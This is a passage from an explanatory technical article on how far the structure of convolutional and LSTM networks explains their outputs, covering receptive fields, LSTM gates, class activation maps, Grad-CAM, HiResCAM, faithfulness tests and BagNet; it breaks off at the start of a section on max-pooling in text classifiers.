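# Interpretable structure in convolutional and LSTM networks, and how far it explains their outputs

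## How convolutional and LSTM networks are built, and what explaining an output requires

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are accurate enough. A convolutional neural network slides small grids of weights across its input, usually an image, and computes a score for the patch under the grid at each position. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a sequence, such as the characters of a text or the daily rainfall over a river basin, one step at a time and carries a vector of stored values from each step to the next.

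Kunihiko Fukushima built an early convolutional network in 1969, with mostly hand-designed weights. Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced LeNet-5 in 1998, and banks used it in cash machines to recognise handwritten digits. In 2012 the convolutional network AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16%, against 26% for the runner-up. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, and it became a standard tool for translation and speech recognition in the 2010s. Transformers, which current large language models use, have since replaced LSTMs in most language work and convolutional networks in much of computer vision. Convolutional networks are still commonly used for image tasks, especially where computing power is limited, and hydrologists still use LSTMs to forecast river flow.

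People often describe convolutional and LSTM networks as partly readable because of their architecture. The internal grids of a convolutional network keep the layout of the image, so a high value seems to show where the network found a pattern. A pooling layer keeps one value out of several, so it seems to show which evidence was kept. An LSTM updates its stored vector only by shrinking the existing values and adding to them, so the vector seems to show what information the network has retained. These are structural interpretations, which assign a meaning to an internal part based on its place in the architecture. Some follow from the arithmetic alone, while others hold only if training happened to make them true, and we have to examine the arithmetic to tell which are which.

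### Convolution and feature maps

A very small example, from Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, has a 3×3 input and a 2×2 grid of weights, which goes by the name of kernel or filter:

```
input      kernel     output
0 1 2      0 1        19 25
3 4 5      2 3        37 43
6 7 8
```

To compute the first output, the network places the kernel over the top-left corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products: 0·0 + 1·1 + 2·3 + 3·4 = 19. Moving the kernel one place to the right gives 25, and the same two positions one row down give 37 and 43. This operation is technically cross-correlation. True convolution flips the kernel first, but the difference doesn't matter because the weights are learned in training. A real layer then adds a constant and usually applies a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers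 with zero.

The output grid is called a feature map. A layer with many kernels produces a stack of these maps, each called a channel.

A second kernel from the same chapter detects vertical edges. It has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, so it subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. The test image is white (1) with a black band (0) four columns wide down the middle. Reading from left to right, the resulting map holds 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the whole map is zero. "This map shows where the vertical edges are" is therefore a correct structural interpretation, and anyone can check it by subtraction. However, if a rectifier follows the layer, it sets the −1s to 0, and the map then shows only the white-to-black edge.

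Dive into Deep Learning then starts from random weights and trains the layer to reproduce the edge map. In one run, the weights after ten rounds are about 1.04 and −0.93, very close to the hand-made kernel's 1 and −1. So training can produce a readable kernel, but here the layer had an edge map as its target. An image classifier is trained only on labels such as "car" or "dog".

Layers after the first are harder to interpret because they take many maps as input. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains that a layer makes each output map by convolving every input map with its own kernel and adding the results position by position. Two input maps and three output maps therefore require six kernels. If an output map holds a 5 at some position, the two input maps may have contributed 5 and 0, 0 and 5, or 8 and −3. The output map shows where the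 5 is, but not how much each input map contributed to it.

The place itself can be worked out exactly. Along each axis the size of the output is

```
o = floor((i + 2p − k) / s) + 1
```

where i is the size of the input, k the size of the kernel, p the number of zeros that pad each border, and s the stride, meaning how many positions the kernel moves at a time. Counting from zero, the value in row r of the map comes from rows s·r − p to s·r − p + k − 1 of the layer's input. This is what entitles anyone to stretch a feature map over a photograph and point at things. The fit at the borders can be slightly loose. A 3×3 kernel with stride 2 and one ring of padding turns a 5×5 input into a 3×3 map, and it turns a 6×6 input into a 3×3 map as well, in which case it never touches the last row and column of the padded input.

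Dumoulin and Visin also write convolution out as a matrix, which shows how much the architecture forbids. A 3×3 kernel on a 4×4 input turns 16 numbers into 4. An unrestricted layer of that shape would have 64 free weights. The convolution has nine distinct ones, repeated in every row, and the other seven entries of each row are zero. Those zeros hold before training, during it and after it. The repetition matters too: Fleuret, in *Convolutions*, notes that if the input shifts, the output shifts in the same way, because the same weights apply everywhere. (With a stride of 2 this is exact only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and the borders spoil it a little.)

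### Receptive fields and pooling

The receptive field of a value is the region of the input that can affect it. For the 19 in the first example, this is the four numbers in the top-left corner. A second 2×2 layer on top would have a single output that depends on all nine inputs. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three 3×3 convolutions, after which each value has a receptive field of 7×7 pixels. In general, a layer with kernel size k widens the field by (k − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) provides the derivations and software that maps a feature back to the region of the input it could have come from.

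The theoretical receptive field includes every pixel that could affect the output value, but pixels at its centre have many more routes to the output than pixels at its rim. In one dimension, with three layers of width three, the seven inputs have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 and each corner pixel has one. With equal weights and no rectifiers, influence is proportional to these counts, which already look like a bell curve. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the influence tends towards a Gaussian as layers are added, and that the effective field, where the influence is noticeable, takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. Researchers measure the effective field with gradients, which show how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the value.

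A pixel outside a unit's theoretical receptive field has no effect on that unit. Inside the field, influence usually concentrates near the center, but a trained network can still rely on pixels near the edge. In deep networks the theoretical field can grow larger than the image, and then it no longer rules out any pixel. A high value in the top-left corner of a late feature map may depend partly on the bottom-right corner of the image. The usual reading, that a high value reflects the corresponding part of the image, is then supported only by the tendency of influence to concentrate near the center.

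Pooling replaces several neighbouring values with one. Max pooling takes the largest value in each patch and average pooling takes the mean, so on the 2×2 output above they would give 43 and 31. If the 19 were raised to 30, the maximum would stay the same but the average would rise. Dumoulin and Visin say the purpose is invariance to small translations, since the maximum doesn't change when a pattern moves by a pixel within its patch. As a result, the layers above no longer receive the pattern's position within the patch. Global average pooling reduces each final map to a single number, but a class activation map, which is a weighted sum of the final maps, can still show where in the image a classifier's evidence for a class lies.

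### The LSTM cell

An LSTM holds two vectors. The cell state c is its internal memory, and the hidden state h is what it passes on to the next step and to the layers above. At step t it receives the input x_t and computes:

```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t-1) + b_g)    candidate values
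c_t = f_t · c_(t-1) + i_t · g_t            cell state
h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)                      hidden state
```

W, U and b are weights. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and the dot multiplies vectors entry by entry. Because gates use σ, their values lie between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The forget gate sets what share of the old memory to keep, so despite its name, a value of 1 keeps everything. The input gate sets how much of the new candidate to add, and the output gate sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state.

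If one unit (one dimension of these vectors) has a cell value of 2, and the next step brings f = 0.9, i = 0.5 and g = −1, the new cell value is 0.9·2 + 0.5·(−1) = 1.3. If the output gate is 0.1, the unit's hidden state is 0.1·tanh(1.3) ≈ 0.09. A cell can thus store a sizeable value for a long time while almost none of it reaches the rest of the network, and a plot of the cell state alone will not show this.

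Writing the recurrence out from an empty memory gives

```
c_t = sum over k = 1..t of (f_(k+1) · ... · f_t) · i_k · g_k
```

The cell state is exactly a sum of one term for each past step, multiplied by every forget gate since. With forget gates at 0.9, a term shrinks to 12% of its original size after twenty steps, and with gates at 0.99 it keeps 82%. Because i·g always lies between −1 and 1, a cell's magnitude can't grow by as much as 1 in a single step, although a closed forget gate can erase its stored value in one.

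Entry k corresponds to the step at which the network reads input k, but it can't be attributed to that input alone. The gates and the candidate at step k also depend on h_(k−1), which is a function of all the earlier inputs. For example, the word "not" three steps before "good" may determine the sign of what the network writes when it reads "good".

### What the wiring fixes and what training fills in

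The wiring of a convolutional network guarantees that a feature map keeps spatial order, but what the map detects depends on how training adjusts the weights to reduce error. A wheel detector may appear if it helps. Training may also produce a channel that responds to round things, to dark curves above grey tarmac, or to both wheels and dog faces. A unit that responds to several unrelated things, as in the last example, is usually called polysemantic. Similarly, an LSTM's equations guarantee a memory that can fade and be added to, but only training can make one of its cells track whether the text is inside quotation marks.

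Training need not produce maps with clear individual meanings, because different sets of maps can give the same outputs. For example, if the next layer uses two maps, A and B, they can be replaced by A + B and A − B. Since A and B can be recovered from their sum and difference, the next layer's weights can be changed to keep every output of the network the same. Each value stays in the same position but now mixes what A and B represented. A rectifier after each map prevents this substitution, and the only changes that can still be made freely are reordering the maps and rescaling them by positive factors. Individual channels are therefore somewhat more natural units to examine in a rectified network, though it is far from guaranteed that any of them will match a word in English.

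### What would count as an explanation

*Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), distinguishes explanations of a network's processing from explanations of its representation. An explanation of processing answers "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" An explanation of representation answers "What information does the network contain?" The survey compares the first to the execution trace of a program and the second to a description of its data structures. If a channel responds to wheels, that is a fact about representation. It becomes part of an explanation of why the network called a picture a car only if someone shows that the later layers used it. Much of the confusion about readable networks comes from mixing up the two kinds of explanation.

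Gilpin and colleagues also separate interpretability, how well a person can understand a description, from completeness, how accurately it covers the network's operation. Printing all of a network's weights and operations gives a perfectly complete explanation of it. ResNet, a widely used convolutional classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about 10 billion operations on a single image. Gilpin and colleagues consider a description more complete when it lets someone anticipate the network's behavior in more situations, but the descriptions that people find easiest to follow are often of little use for predicting it.

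In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) splits transparency into several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time, so its size matters. At one operation per second, ResNet's calculations for one image would take over 300 years. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience varies by a few orders of magnitude at most, which is too little to make ResNet simulatable. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably converges to a unique solution, and deep networks lack it.

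Structural interpretations claim that a network is decomposable. Lipton points out that deep networks have one advantage here because they take raw pixels or words as inputs, while a competing linear model may need heavily engineered inputs that are hard to interpret. But he also warns that intuitive readings of parts are fragile even in simple models. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. An interpretation of one channel among several hundred in a deep network deserves at least as much suspicion.

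Researchers still use Lipton's terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three properties. It counts only shallow decision trees and short formulas as simulatable, and these are far smaller than an image classifier. There is no standard test of simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured it as the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly, and cites earlier work that used the gap between people's numerical guesses and the true output.

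Stepping through a network's calculations may not be enough to explain its output. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, stated as high-level rules. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. She argues that none of the three guarantees another, and neural networks are her clearest example. Someone with the weights could trace every neuron's response to a new image and so predict the classification, but would still not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. The network would therefore remain functionally opaque.

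Creel's account also allows for partial success. When Google researchers generated images that an image classifier would label "dumbbell", the pictures contained forearms and biceps as well as weights. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it exposed that too many dumbbells in the training data were in people's hands. The images also showed that "dumbbell" was too narrow a label for what the network had learned, though they didn't reveal the rule by which it classifies anything.

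An explanation can sound right without being true of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must pass the same tests as an explanation added afterwards. They give attention as a cautionary example, because many researchers had read its weights as a direct display of what mattered to a model until experiments cast doubt on that reading. Feature maps and memory cells can also look like such a display.

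Jacovi and Goldberg rule out testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because that measures plausibility. A common alternative is erasure, which removes the parts that the explanation marks as important to see whether the output changes, then removes the parts it marks as unimportant to see whether the output stays the same. Erasure assumes that parts contribute independently, which is doubtful in a network that combines them through sums and gates. It also produces an input or an internal state unlike any in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests are proxies with different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend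 asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. This suits structural interpretations, since many of them are exact in one layer and only approximate in the next.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a useful explanation may not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. An explanation's faithfulness therefore needs to be checked separately from its usefulness. A test of whether a person understands the network must also ask them to predict the network's output, including its mistakes, rather than the correct answer.

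These distinctions can be reduced to four questions about any part of a network that someone claims to be able to interpret. The two-weight edge kernel, considered on its own, illustrates good answers to them.

1. What does the construction guarantee, whatever weights training finds? Each value in the kernel's map depends on two neighbouring pixels and on nothing else.
2. At which layer is the reading exact, and where does it become approximate? The map of vertical edges is exact as it leaves the kernel. A rectifier then deletes half the edges, and the next convolution adds what remains to other maps.
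3. Do interventions confirm it? An intervention sets an internal value to a chosen level, and an ablation removes a part or sets it to zero. If later layers use the map as an edge map, then writing a 1 where there is no edge should change the output in the way that a real edge would.
4. Can a person use the reading to predict the output? Anyone who can subtract can fill in the edge map from the image. Predicting "car" from several hundred maps, each the sum of several hundred others, is a different matter, and it takes an experiment with people to find out whether they can do it.

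## Global average pooling and the class activation map

Early convolutional classifiers usually ended in dense layers, which flatten the final feature maps into one list and give each value its own weight for every output. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) replaced these layers with global average pooling. Its last convolutional layer produces one feature map per category, and the pooling takes the mean of each map. The means go directly into a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Averaging has no weights to train, whereas a dense layer between ten maps of 8×8 values and ten categories would have 6,400.

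Lin and colleagues used global average pooling mainly to stop the network from memorising its training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their network had a test error of 10.41% with global average pooling and 11.59% with a dense layer. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen values during training, lowered the dense network's error to 10.88%. In a more conventional network, the dense layer with dropout had a slightly lower error than global average pooling, 15.99% against 16.46%. Lin and colleagues suggested that ordinary convolutional layers may be too weak to produce a good map for a whole category. Their own layers run a small neural network at every position.

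Lin and colleagues also claimed that the final maps "can be easily interpreted as categories confidence maps". The link between each map and its category follows from the architecture, because the score for "car" is the mean of the car map. There is weaker support for the idea that the map shows where the car is. Shuffling the map's values wouldn't change its mean, so the training error doesn't directly reward the network for putting high values at the car's location. Any match between high values and location has to come from the convolutional layers below, whose values depend mostly on nearby pixels. Lin and colleagues checked for this match by eye. They displayed the top 10% of activations for some example images and found the strongest ones roughly where the object was, especially for structured objects such as cars. They didn't count how often this happened.

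### Swapping the sums

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, dropped the requirement of one map per category. Their networks can have any number of final maps, and a single layer of class weights follows the averaging. If f_k(x,y) is the value of map k at position (x,y), w_k is the weight of map k for the class in question, and N is the number of positions, the class score is

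```
S = Σ_k w_k · [ (1/N) Σ_(x,y) f_k(x,y) ]
  = Σ_(x,y) (1/N) · [ Σ_k w_k f_k(x,y) ]
```

The first line is what the network computes: average each map, then take the weighted sum. The second line adds the same terms in another order, first across the maps at each position and then across positions. The expression in its square brackets is the class activation map. Its average over all positions is the class score. (Zhou and colleagues sum where this formula averages, which only changes the scale, and they set the layer's added constant to zero.)

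Suppose that there are two final maps of 2×2 values, and that the class has weight 3 for map 1 and weight −1 for map 2:

```
map 1     map 2     contribution to the score
4 0       0 0         3     0
0 0       2 2       −0.5  −0.5
```

Both maps have a mean of 1, so the score is 3·1 − 1·1 = 2. The top-left position contributes 3·4/4 = 3, each of the bottom positions contributes −1·2/4 = −0.5, and the four contributions add up to 2. If we set both maps to zero at the top-left position, the score falls by exactly 3, to −1, as the decomposition predicts.

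This decomposition covers only one class's score, but a classifier chooses between classes. Suppose a rival class has weight 2 for both maps. Its score is 4, with contributions of 2, 0, 1 and 1, so the network prefers the rival. The top-left corner is the only bright spot in the original class's heat map, but it favors that class less than the map suggests, because it adds 3 to that class's score and 2 to the rival's. Subtracting the rival's contributions from the original's gives 1, 0, −1.5 and −1.5, which sum to −2. This difference map explains why the rival won, which neither heat map can explain alone.

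The probabilities don't fully determine the individual heat maps, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If we added 5 to every class's weight for map 1, every probability would stay the same, but every heat map would become brighter in the top-left corner.

### How well the maps locate objects

Zhou and colleagues tested whether their maps could locate objects. They took three existing classifiers (AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet), removed the last layers, and added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 maps, global average pooling and a softmax. They trained these networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, with class labels but no information about where the objects were. To turn a class activation map into a box, they kept the positions above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

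The ImageNet localization benchmark allows five guesses per image and requires both the right class and an accurate box. The modified GoogLeNet, trained without boxes, failed on 42.9% of the test images. A hand-tuned rule that proposed tight and loose boxes for the top classes reduced the error to 37.1%. That is only 2.9 percentage points above the error of an AlexNet trained on boxes (34.2%), but 10.4 points above that of a GoogLeNet trained on boxes (26.7%). On photographs of 200 bird species, the maps gave an adequate box for 41.0% of the images, compared with 5.5% by chance.

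The changes made classification less accurate. For most of the networks, the error rose by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's first-guess error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and Zhou and colleagues had to add two convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%. Average pooling located objects somewhat better than max pooling, with a five-guess error of 43.0% compared with 45.3% on the validation images. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is because a high average requires high values over the whole object, while a high maximum needs only one distinctive part.

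These results show that the classifiers' evidence often lies on the object, but they don't test whether the maps are faithful. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, give the example of a classifier that recognises trains by their tracks. A faithful heat map would highlight the tracks and score poorly on localization, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the train would score well. They conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to measure an explanation's correctness, although with a method already known to be faithful it can show whether a network relies on backgrounds.

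### From the last feature map to the image

The sum is exact over positions in the last feature map. To make the class activation map readable, Zhou and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the photograph and overlay it. This assumes that each position represents the pixels beneath it.

In the modified VGGnet, the map has 14×14 positions and the image 224×224 pixels, so each position covers 16×16 pixels. But by the rule given earlier, its receptive field is 228 pixels wide, wider than the whole image. The pixels near the center of the field probably matter most, but a bright spot over a dog's head may still depend partly on the grass in the corner of the image.

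The last map is also coarse. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note that final maps for standard images are typically 7×7 or 14×14, and that stretching them introduces artefacts and hides fine detail. A dermatologist who wants to know whether a classifier used the irregular border of a mole would learn little from a blob over the whole mole. Earlier layers have finer maps, but heat maps made from them tend to be noisy and less specific to a class.

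### Grad-CAM and the averaging problem

A class activation map requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one layer of weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted heat maps for other convolutional networks without rebuilding or retraining them, including networks that caption images or answer questions about them. In such a network a map has no single class weight, so they make one by averaging the gradients of the class score over the map:

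```
α_k = (1/N) Σ_(x,y) ∂S/∂f_k(x,y)
heat map(x,y) = max(0, Σ_k α_k f_k(x,y))
```

The maximum removes negative evidence so that the map shows only what supports the class. In a network that ends in global average pooling, every gradient in map k is w_k/N, so averaging changes nothing and Grad-CAM gives the positive part of the class activation map. On VGG-16, a widely used version of VGGnet, Grad-CAM located objects about as well as the class activation map did in the rebuilt network (46.4% error for Grad-CAM and 45.1% for the class activation map, with five guesses), and it kept the original network's better classification accuracy.

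The gain in generality costs exactness. Draelos and Carin point out that a dense layer can give different weights to different places in the same map, and Grad-CAM averages these differences away. A single map is enough to illustrate this:

```
feature map   weights   contributions   Grad-CAM
4 0           2  0      8  0            1 0
0 4           0 −1      0 −4            0 1
```

The class score is 8 − 4 = 4. The average weight is (2 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.25. Multiplying the map by 0.25 makes the two corners equally bright, even though the bottom-right corner lowered the score by 4.

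Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the maps, which gives the contributions 8, 0, 0 and −4. They prove that, for a network with one dense layer after its last convolution, these contributions add up to the class score, apart from the dense layer's bias. The proof doesn't hold for two or more dense layers, and they know of no gradient method with this guarantee for every architecture. For sensitive uses, they recommend either HiResCAM on a network with a single dense layer or the class activation map on a network built for it. Many later classifiers, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, end in global average pooling, and at their last convolutional layer Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the class activation map agree.

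Draelos and Carin then measured how far the two kinds of heat map lay from "the locations the model used" on 1,449 photographs of everyday objects. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but this follows from their definition of the locations used, which relies on the same products that HiResCAM displays. Grad-CAM's distance was above zero for every class in both networks they tried, which shows that its averaging makes a difference in practice.

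Grad-CAM's errors can also make its maps look better. In one of those networks, a variant of ResNet, its maps overlapped the objects slightly more than HiResCAM's (31.8% versus 29.1%), and online workers judged them more focused on the named object for most classes. The errors were more serious in chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM located the network's evidence in the lungs.

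### A network that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a test in which the right answer is partly known in advance. They trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet with a band of weights fixed at zero, so that the dense layers receive nothing from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature map. By tracing the receptive fields back to the image, they found that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, can't affect the output. The network still put the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the mask.

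Each test image stacks two animals of the same species, one in the usable part of the picture and one mostly in the dead zone. One hundred of the images are cut-and-pasted photographs, and another 100 were made by an image generator. To measure how much of each heat map lay in the dead zone, they divided the length of that part of the map (the square root of its summed squares) by the length of the whole map, a ratio that would be zero for a faithful map.

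Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the pasted photographs and 21.6% on the generated ones. Five related methods ranged from 18.5% to 32.7%, and EigenCAM scored 51.7% and 55.8%. A heat map of uniform brightness would score 49% on this measure. Grad-CAM is well below that, but it still highlights an animal that had no influence on the answer.

HiResCAM got 0%, because the gradients in the masked rows are zero, but it has the opposite fault of leaving out pixels that the network can use. Once enlarged, its map is blank over the lower 61% of the image, and more than half of that area (some 37% of the image) can still affect the output. These pixels, between the dead zone and the visible part of the heat map, lie beneath masked positions but within the receptive fields of unmasked ones. A heat map can therefore correctly show which positions of the last layer count without correctly showing which parts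 of the photograph do.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the problem appears before any training. In a simple network with random weights, one dense layer and more than 20 kernels, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't blank, including in the half that the dense layer ignores. This proof is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network, because the weighted sum at such a place is random and the final maximum sets its negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The trained network's result doesn't count against networks that end in global average pooling, however, because they give every position in a final map the same weight and so can't ignore one band of positions while using another.

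### Recent tests of faithfulness

Most tests of heat maps since then remove parts of the image. A deletion test replaces pixels, usually with a blur, starting with the brightest in the heat map, and records how fast the class probability falls. An insertion test starts from the blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the probability curve, which lies between 0 and 1. A good heat map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

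*BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which classifies tree species from photographs of bark, includes such a test on 200 images. Grad-CAM scored 0.298 on deletion and 0.476 on insertion, compared with 0.342 and 0.354 for a random ordering. Grad-CAM's ordering therefore carries some information, but its advantage of 0.044 on deletion is small compared with the variation between images (a spread of 0.154). The paper attributes this to bark being a texture, with evidence spread over the whole trunk and no small region that is decisive. That is plausible, and it means that a forester can learn little from a bright spot on a trunk about why the network predicted one species rather than another.

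Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with a more elaborate weighting, often produces sharper maps, but these can leave out more of what the network relies on. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), its maps were confined to the fingers, while Grad-CAM's covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Grad-CAM's maps scored better on both deletion (0.081 against 0.110) and insertion (0.888 against 0.774). When only the highlighted region remained visible, the network's confidence fell by 97% with Grad-CAM++ and by 54% with Grad-CAM. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a small network for diagnosing crop diseases, showed the same pattern, with drops of 62% for Grad-CAM++ and 42% for Grad-CAM.

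The confidence drops are less trustworthy than the deletion and insertion scores. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a heat map that highlights everything leaves the image intact, so the confidence doesn't fall and the map gets a perfect score. Broad maps have an advantage for the same reason. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they tried a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels. It did about as well as real heat maps on the confidence drop, and also on ADCC, a combined measure meant to penalise such tricks. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so the sign-language result is harder to dismiss.

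To test which measures can be trusted, Domeniconi and colleagues made images in which they knew where the evidence lay. They pasted circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape had the same range of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help identify it, and the networks named about 99% of the shapes correctly. The true evidence therefore had to lie on the shape. Of the measures they compared, the confidence drop agreed least with the true answer. A measure called ROAD did much better. It compares the effect of removing the most important pixels with that of removing the least important, and fills the gaps by blending in their surroundings. Their own measure, which combines ROAD with penalties for large and unstable maps, agreed best on these images and did about as well as ROAD on a second artificial set. However, a network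 could identify a filled square from its corners alone, in which case marking the whole square as evidence would not be quite right.

They also tried to make the maps finer by multiplying heat maps from shallow and deep layers, which keeps only the pixels that are bright in all of them and so loses anything that one map missed. This raised the score on their measure from 0.37 to 0.51 for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-18, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer.

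*AgroVisNet* also reports a check with random weights. Randomising the classifier and the last stage of the network made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform, so the maps depend on what the network learned and don't merely trace outlines in the photograph. However, a method can pass this check and still highlight the wrong places. Grad-CAM had passed an earlier version years before the masked network exposed its errors.

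Results on other architectures also show that the most faithful method can differ from the one that localizes objects best. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) introduces a method that beat Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on deletion and insertion for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network of the 2020s, but Score-CAM's maps overlapped the outlines of the animals best. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes evaluation as a persistent source of disagreement.

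### BagNet: small patches and exact scores

The enlargement problem goes away if each position in the last map can depend only on a small patch of the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such a network by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, which don't widen the receptive field. Each position in the last layer then depends on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A linear classifier gives each patch a score for every class, and the average over all patches is the class score. The arithmetic is the same as for a class activation map, but here each position in the heat map corresponds to a patch that can be cut out of the image.

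The restriction reduced accuracy less than one might expect. With patches 33 pixels wide, BagNet had the right class among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With patches 17 pixels wide, it reached 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet. VGG-16, which has no such limit, reached 90.1%. Before deep learning, the best classifiers that counted small visual features and ignored their arrangement reached up to 75%. BagNet processes about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because it shrinks its feature maps less.

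If we alter several places in an image that are further apart than BagNet's patch size, the total change in a class score equals the sum of the changes that each alteration would cause alone. A photograph of five loose wheels can give BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because BagNet does not require a frame and a saddle. Brendel and Bethge also showed that the heat maps can be reduced almost to a count of patches. For some thresholds, they could replace every patch score with 1 if it lay above the threshold and 0 if it did not, and lose only three or four points of accuracy.

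Patch scores also make some mistakes easy to trace. BagNet mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the patches with the strongest evidence contained the rounded edges of green cucumber slices. It recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers often hold a tench up for the camera. It recognised book jackets mainly by their text, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites.

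This carries over to ordinary networks to some extent. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares ranked highest in BagNet's 17-pixel heat maps, VGG-16's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.15. Masking with the best of four gradient-based methods computed on VGG-16 itself lowered it to 0.16. On ResNet-50 the corresponding figures were 0.26 and 0.38. BagNet's heat maps thus identified evidence that other networks relied on, although the comparison didn't include class activation maps or Grad-CAM. Distant parts of an image hardly interacted in VGG-16 but did in deeper, more accurate networks, so a sum of independent patches describes the computation in those networks less well.

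*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) describes a convolutional network whose raw feature maps are intended to serve as class heat maps without further calculation. In the network's second-to-last layer, these maps match Grad-CAM exactly, which saves a step but can't make them more faithful than Grad-CAM. In a test that removed pixels, methods based on perturbing the image could find areas whose removal raised the network's accuracy. Grad-CAM and the raw maps could not, perhaps because they show only positive evidence.

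BagNet's heat maps give the exact score for each patch but don't show how the pixels inside it produce that score. A deep network turns the pixels into 2,048 features before the linear classifier weighs them. People chose the label "fingers" after looking at the highest-scoring patches, but the score could depend on skin colour, parallel edges or the green background. Nobody has labelled the many patches with middling scores. Someone with the heat maps for every class can add up the scores and always identify the class the network chooses, but predicting those scores from the photograph would require knowing what the network responds to inside each patch.

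## Max-pooling and what it discards

Global average pooling lets every position contribute to a class score. Max-pooling keeps only the highest value, and its output looks easier to explain because anyone can look up where that value came from. This works best in a small text classifier, where the position holds a short, readable phrase. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) examines how much such phrases explain.

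### From words to a verdict

The networks judged whether a review was positive or negative. Separate networks were trained on about 10,000 snippets of movie reviews, 200,000 reviews of electronic products and 560,000 Yelp reviews of businesses.

The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of 50 numbers that tends to be similar for words with similar uses. A filter that spans three words has 150 weights, and the network slides it along the text to score each three-word phrase, as an image kernel scores patches of pixels. The network then keeps each filter's highest score over the whole text, applies a rectifier, and passes the results to one layer of class weights:

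```
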